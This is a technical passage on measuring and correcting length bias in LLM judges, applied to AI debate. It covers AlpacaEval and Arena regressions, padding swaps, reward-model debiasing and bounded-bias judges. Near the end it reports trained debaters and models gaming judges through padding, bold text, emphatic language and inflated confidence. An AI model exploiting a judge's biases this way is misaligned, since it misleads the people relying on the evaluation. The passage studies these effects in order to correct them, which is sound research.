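Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in per cent against GPT-4 Turbo with its standard prompt, for three of the six models.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: standard | Corrected: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
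| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction almost removed the effect of the prompt for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real quality, because a detailed answer can be more useful. Across all six models, the relative standard deviation of win rates over the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

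Later work found that developers could still influence the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a Llama 3 8B model to obey length instructions. When only the requested length changed, the model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (*p* = 0.07). The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more strongly than Chatbot Arena's voters did. Those voters may favour length too, so the match doesn't establish that the corrected ranking is a better measure of quality.

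### Where the method stands in 2026

Similar regressions are now common on leaderboards based on human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced one for Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, with terms for length and for formatting such as headings and lists. Arena found that length had the largest effect. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

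It is less clear whether the corrected rankings are better. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the correction for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In the researchers' own analysis, a fuller correction that also covered vocabulary and sentence structure moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places.

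The fully corrected ranking agreed less closely than the raw ranking with most independent tests of ability. Across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do, was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.64 for the fully corrected one. The fully corrected ranking also had a lower correlation with five of the six more specialised benchmarks. Better models may write fuller and clearer answers, in which case the correction removes part of what makes them better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side.

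### Adapting the regression to debate

No published debate experiment appears to have included a length term in its ratings. Khan and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from wins and losses alone. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) did the same, and controlled length only through the word limit in the debaters' instructions.

A version for debate could be

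log-odds that A beats B = (*s*_A − *s*_B) + *β* × (*w*_A − *w*_B)/100 + *a*ₓ × side + *c* × order.

Here *s* is a debater's skill, *w* is the number of words it wrote, and *β* is the value of 100 extra words to this judge. The third term replaces AlpacaEval's instruction difficulty. In a debate, one side usually has the correct answer, so its task is easier. "Side" is +1 if A defends the first of the two answers listed for question x and −1 if it defends the second, and *a*ₓ measures how much easier the first answer is to defend. Estimating *a*ₓ doesn't require knowing which answer is correct, but each pair of debaters should argue both sides of a question, or the advantage of the easier side could look like skill. "Order" is +1 if A speaks first and −1 if B does, and *c* is the judge's position bias.

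Dubois and colleagues estimated a separate length effect for each chatbot. In debate, it makes more sense to use one *β* per judge, shared by all debaters, because the aim is to measure the judge's bias. This also leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

Suppose debater A beats debater B in 69% of their debates, which is log-odds of 0.8, and always writes 100 words more. If the extra 100 words raise A's log-odds with the judge by 0.4, A's log-odds at equal length are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is a win rate of 60%. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so A's lead falls from 139 points to 69.

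The corrected figure is only as precise as the estimate of *β*. If the 95% interval for the value of 100 words runs from 0.1 to 0.7, A's corrected win rate could be anything from 67% down to 52%, before allowing for chance in the original results. If the length difference varies between debates, the regression should use each debate's actual difference, because an average may not show that a few debates were very unequal.

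### Correcting one verdict

The same subtraction can reverse a verdict. Suppose the judge leans towards A by 0.3 log-odds, or 57%, in a debate where A wrote 100 more words than B. Subtracting 0.4 leaves −0.1, so at equal length the judge would give A only 48% and B would win.

With the same interval of 0.1 to 0.7, however, the corrected probability for A ranges from 55% to 40%, so we can't tell from the data whether the judge would have chosen A or B at equal length. *β* is also an average, so this judge may have given the extra words no weight in this debate. Errors of this kind partly cancel out in a rating based on many debates, but not in a single verdict.

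A bare verdict of "A" can't be corrected this way, because it doesn't show how strongly the judge favored A. The judge has to state a probability or vote several times. Even eight votes give only a rough measure, since the log-odds jump from 0 for a 4–4 split to 0.51 for a 5–3 split, and are infinite for an 8–0 split.

For single verdicts, the project should measure *β* from the judge's stated probabilities. If the log-odds for a side are on average 0.8 higher when that side has 100 words of padding than when its opponent does, each 100 words adds 0.4, because moving the padding changes the length difference by 200 words. A value calculated from wins and losses may not fit the stated probabilities, because a judge can be overconfident or underconfident in them.

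### Estimating the value of 100 words

The safest source for *β* is the padding swap described earlier, in which experimenters lengthen each side of the same debate in turn. In the invented results for that test, the judge chose the longer side in both copies of 20 debates and the shorter side in both copies of four. If the padding was 100 words, then

2*β* = log(20/4) ≈ 1.61,

so 100 words are worth about 0.8. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.3.

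Comparing the judge's average accuracy under the two conditions, 88% and 72%, would give only 0.52. The averages mix questions on which the judge was almost certain, where padding rarely changes the verdict, with questions where padding has a large effect. The regression's question term corrects for this by comparing verdicts on the same question.

At these rates, estimating *β* to within 0.1 takes about 3,000 debates. A model judge would read two copies of each in both orders, about 16 million tokens in total, which would cost around $80 at $5 per million. Generating the debates would cost more. With human judges, two verdicts per debate would cost about $48,000 at $8 each, so a project that relies on human judges will usually have only a rough estimate of *β*.

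The value also has to be measured on the same judge and kind of debate it will be used to correct. Soumik's five judges differed widely in how much they favoured padding, so a value measured on one judge could make another's results worse. The starting length matters too. In the French data, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones, so a hundred extra words may matter much more in a debate with 100-word speeches than in one with 1,000-word speeches.

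### When the extra words contain evidence

Estimating *β* from ordinary debates takes less work, but the estimate includes the value of what the extra words say. If a debater writes more when it has more quotes, a regression on its ordinary debates will count part of those quotes' value as length bias, and the correction would penalise the debater for presenting evidence.

In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the same two models argued at three target lengths. A regression could give each model one skill value and estimate *β* from the differences in length, but *β* would also reflect any extra quotes in the longer arguments.

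Adding a term for the number of new verified quotes would help, but it would count a decisive quote and a trivial one equally. Arena faced a similar problem when it added the emotional tone of answers to its regression. Arena's *Sentiment Control* warns that a positive tone may correlate with quality in ways the data do not record.

When *β* is estimated from padded copies, it measures how far padding alone moves the judge. Suppose a debater adds 100 words containing a decisive quote, and the judge moves 1.5 log-odds towards that side. Subtracting the 0.4 that 100 words of padding would have produced leaves 1.1 for the evidence, provided the effects of length and evidence are additive.

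The regression also needs each debater to write both long and short speeches, a condition statisticians call positivity. If one debater always writes 300 words and the other always writes 100, their results can't separate skill from length, and the correction depends entirely on a value of *β* from elsewhere. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether this condition holds. One of the models in that study wrote 1,883 more characters per answer after training, so its corrected win rate may be unreliable. A debate project can avoid the problem by asking every debater for speeches of several lengths.

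Before adopting the correction, a project should test it on debates with known answers that it did not use to estimate *β*. The corrected verdicts should be right more often than the raw ones when the wrong side wrote more, and not much less often when the correct side wrote more.

### Length-matched comparisons

Comparing only speeches of similar length avoids the need for a regression. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes this for AlpacaEval, matching each chatbot's answer with a baseline answer of about the same length. A debate project could calculate ratings only from debates in which the two sides' word counts differ by less than 10%. This requires no assumption about how length affects the judge, but it may discard most of the data. The remaining debates may also be unusual, for example if one debater is brief only on easy questions.

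Dubois and colleagues tested a related method that keeps all the data. It calculates one win rate for questions on which the chatbot's answer is longer and another for those on which it is shorter, then averages the two. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, but the method was easy to cheat. If a chatbot writes more on only five questions, wins four of them and loses the other 800, its average is (80% + 0%)/2 = 40%. In the truncation test, GPT-4's win rate rose by 40.8 points under this method and by 8.5 under the regression.

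### Reward models that separate length from quality

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores each answer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one design, ODIN, that learns separate scores for quality and length and uses only the quality score to train the chatbot. A debate project could train a judge the same way, but would need many judged debates and a model whose weights it can change.

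Training a reward model to ignore length can overcorrect and bias it against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer that was either concise (171 words) or verbose (477 words). A model unaffected by length should choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was verbose, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

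Fein and colleagues corrected the finished models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, from which it calculates the score. The researchers averaged these lists for verbose correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction *p* that represents verbosity. After scaling *p* to length 1, they removed that direction from every answer:

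*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

This narrowed the accuracy gap between verbose and concise answers in both older and newer models, without making them less accurate on the concise ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also adjusts reward models that are already trained, and corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length. Neither method works on a judge available only through a company's interface, whereas the regression needs only the verdicts and word counts.

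### Judges with bounded bias

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit how far a bias can move a judge's scores, instead of estimating its direction and subtracting it. They first change an answer in a way that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting, and record how far the score moves. Repeating this many times gives the typical size of the shift, *D* (the root mean square). They then pull all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. The guarantee is

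P(change in the scores > *τ*) ≤ *δ*.

With *τ* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.01, there is at most a 1% probability that a change of the kind tested moves the scores by more than half a point.

The proof requires *τ* to exceed *D* × √(2/*δ*), so with these settings *D* must be below about 0.035. If padding typically moved a score by 0.35 points, the method would have to divide the scores by ten, and a real one-point difference between two debaters would become 0.1 points.

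Shrinking the scores leaves them in the same order, so a debater who leads only because of padding would still lead, by a smaller margin. The noise could reverse a close result in either direction. The method therefore helps prevent a biased judge from appearing too certain, but it doesn't give the verdict the judge would have reached if both sides had written the same amount.

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on a chatbot benchmark, and the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original ones. They measured the effects of formatting and of inconsistent use of scoring criteria, but not of length. The guarantee also covers only the batch of answers tested and biases no larger than those measured.

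### Training against a corrected score

A corrected score can also serve as a reward. Arnesen and colleagues tried several rewards for debaters, including one based on the log-odds of the judge's confidence *C* in the debater's side. On that scale, the correction is a simple subtraction:

reward = log(*C*/(1 − *C*)) − *β* × words/100.

In the earlier example of two speeches making the same argument, the judge was 60% confident after the padded one and 55% after the concise one, a difference of 0.20 in log-odds. If the padding was 50 words and *β* is 0.4 per 100 words, the correction is also 0.20, and the two speeches score almost equally in training. If the project wrongly set *β* at 0.8, the concise speech would win by 0.20. Training would then push debaters to cut the 50 words even if they contained some useful evidence.

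Even an accurate correction for length leaves other ways to influence the judge. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using a reward model's score minus a fixed penalty per 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared when they trained it without the penalty. Their penalty applied to every token and was not based on a measured bias, so a smaller, measured correction might do less harm.

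Lamparth and colleagues also proved that testing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this problem. The corrected reward may look equally good on those answers whether the bias has gone, moved to another feature or turned into a bias against length. The differences appear only in what a model writes after being trained with that reward. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in this kind of training, and none reported enough evidence to rule out the last two possibilities.

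Choosing among drafts creates the same risk, even without training. Fein and colleagues warn that a correction based on the overall relationship between length and reward may fail when a model picks the best of several answers to one prompt. Khan and colleagues' debaters selected their speeches this way. A project should therefore test the correction on the drafts it selects.

### Which method to use

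The regression is the best choice for ranking debaters if the project has measured *β* on padded copies and each debater has written speeches of different lengths. The corrected ratings should appear beside the raw ones, with intervals that include the uncertainty in *β*. If the raw and corrected ratings order two debaters differently, a new set of debates at equal length can settle which debater is better. Length-matched comparisons are a useful check when there are enough of them.

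For a single question, the correction works better as a warning than as a new verdict. If subtracting some plausible value of *β* would reverse the result, the project can have the same debaters argue again at equal length, or send the transcript to a judge that has passed the padding swap. In the example above, the judge's lean of 0.3 towards A would call for one of these checks, but a lean of 2 would not, because it would still be 1.3 after the largest plausible correction.

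For training rewards, a length limit is safer than a correction because it leaves the debater little to gain from any remaining error in *β*. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reduced the critic's reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. Unlike a penalty on every word, this gives a debater no reason to cut a useful sentence from a speech already within the limit. But with a limit of 150 words, the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language to persuade, and occasionally dominated the debate.

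If a project uses a corrected reward, it should repeat the padding swap on new speeches throughout training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend also tracking expressed confidence, flattery and correctness, and testing with at least two different starting models. In debate, the share of bold text and the number of unsupported details are also worth tracking.
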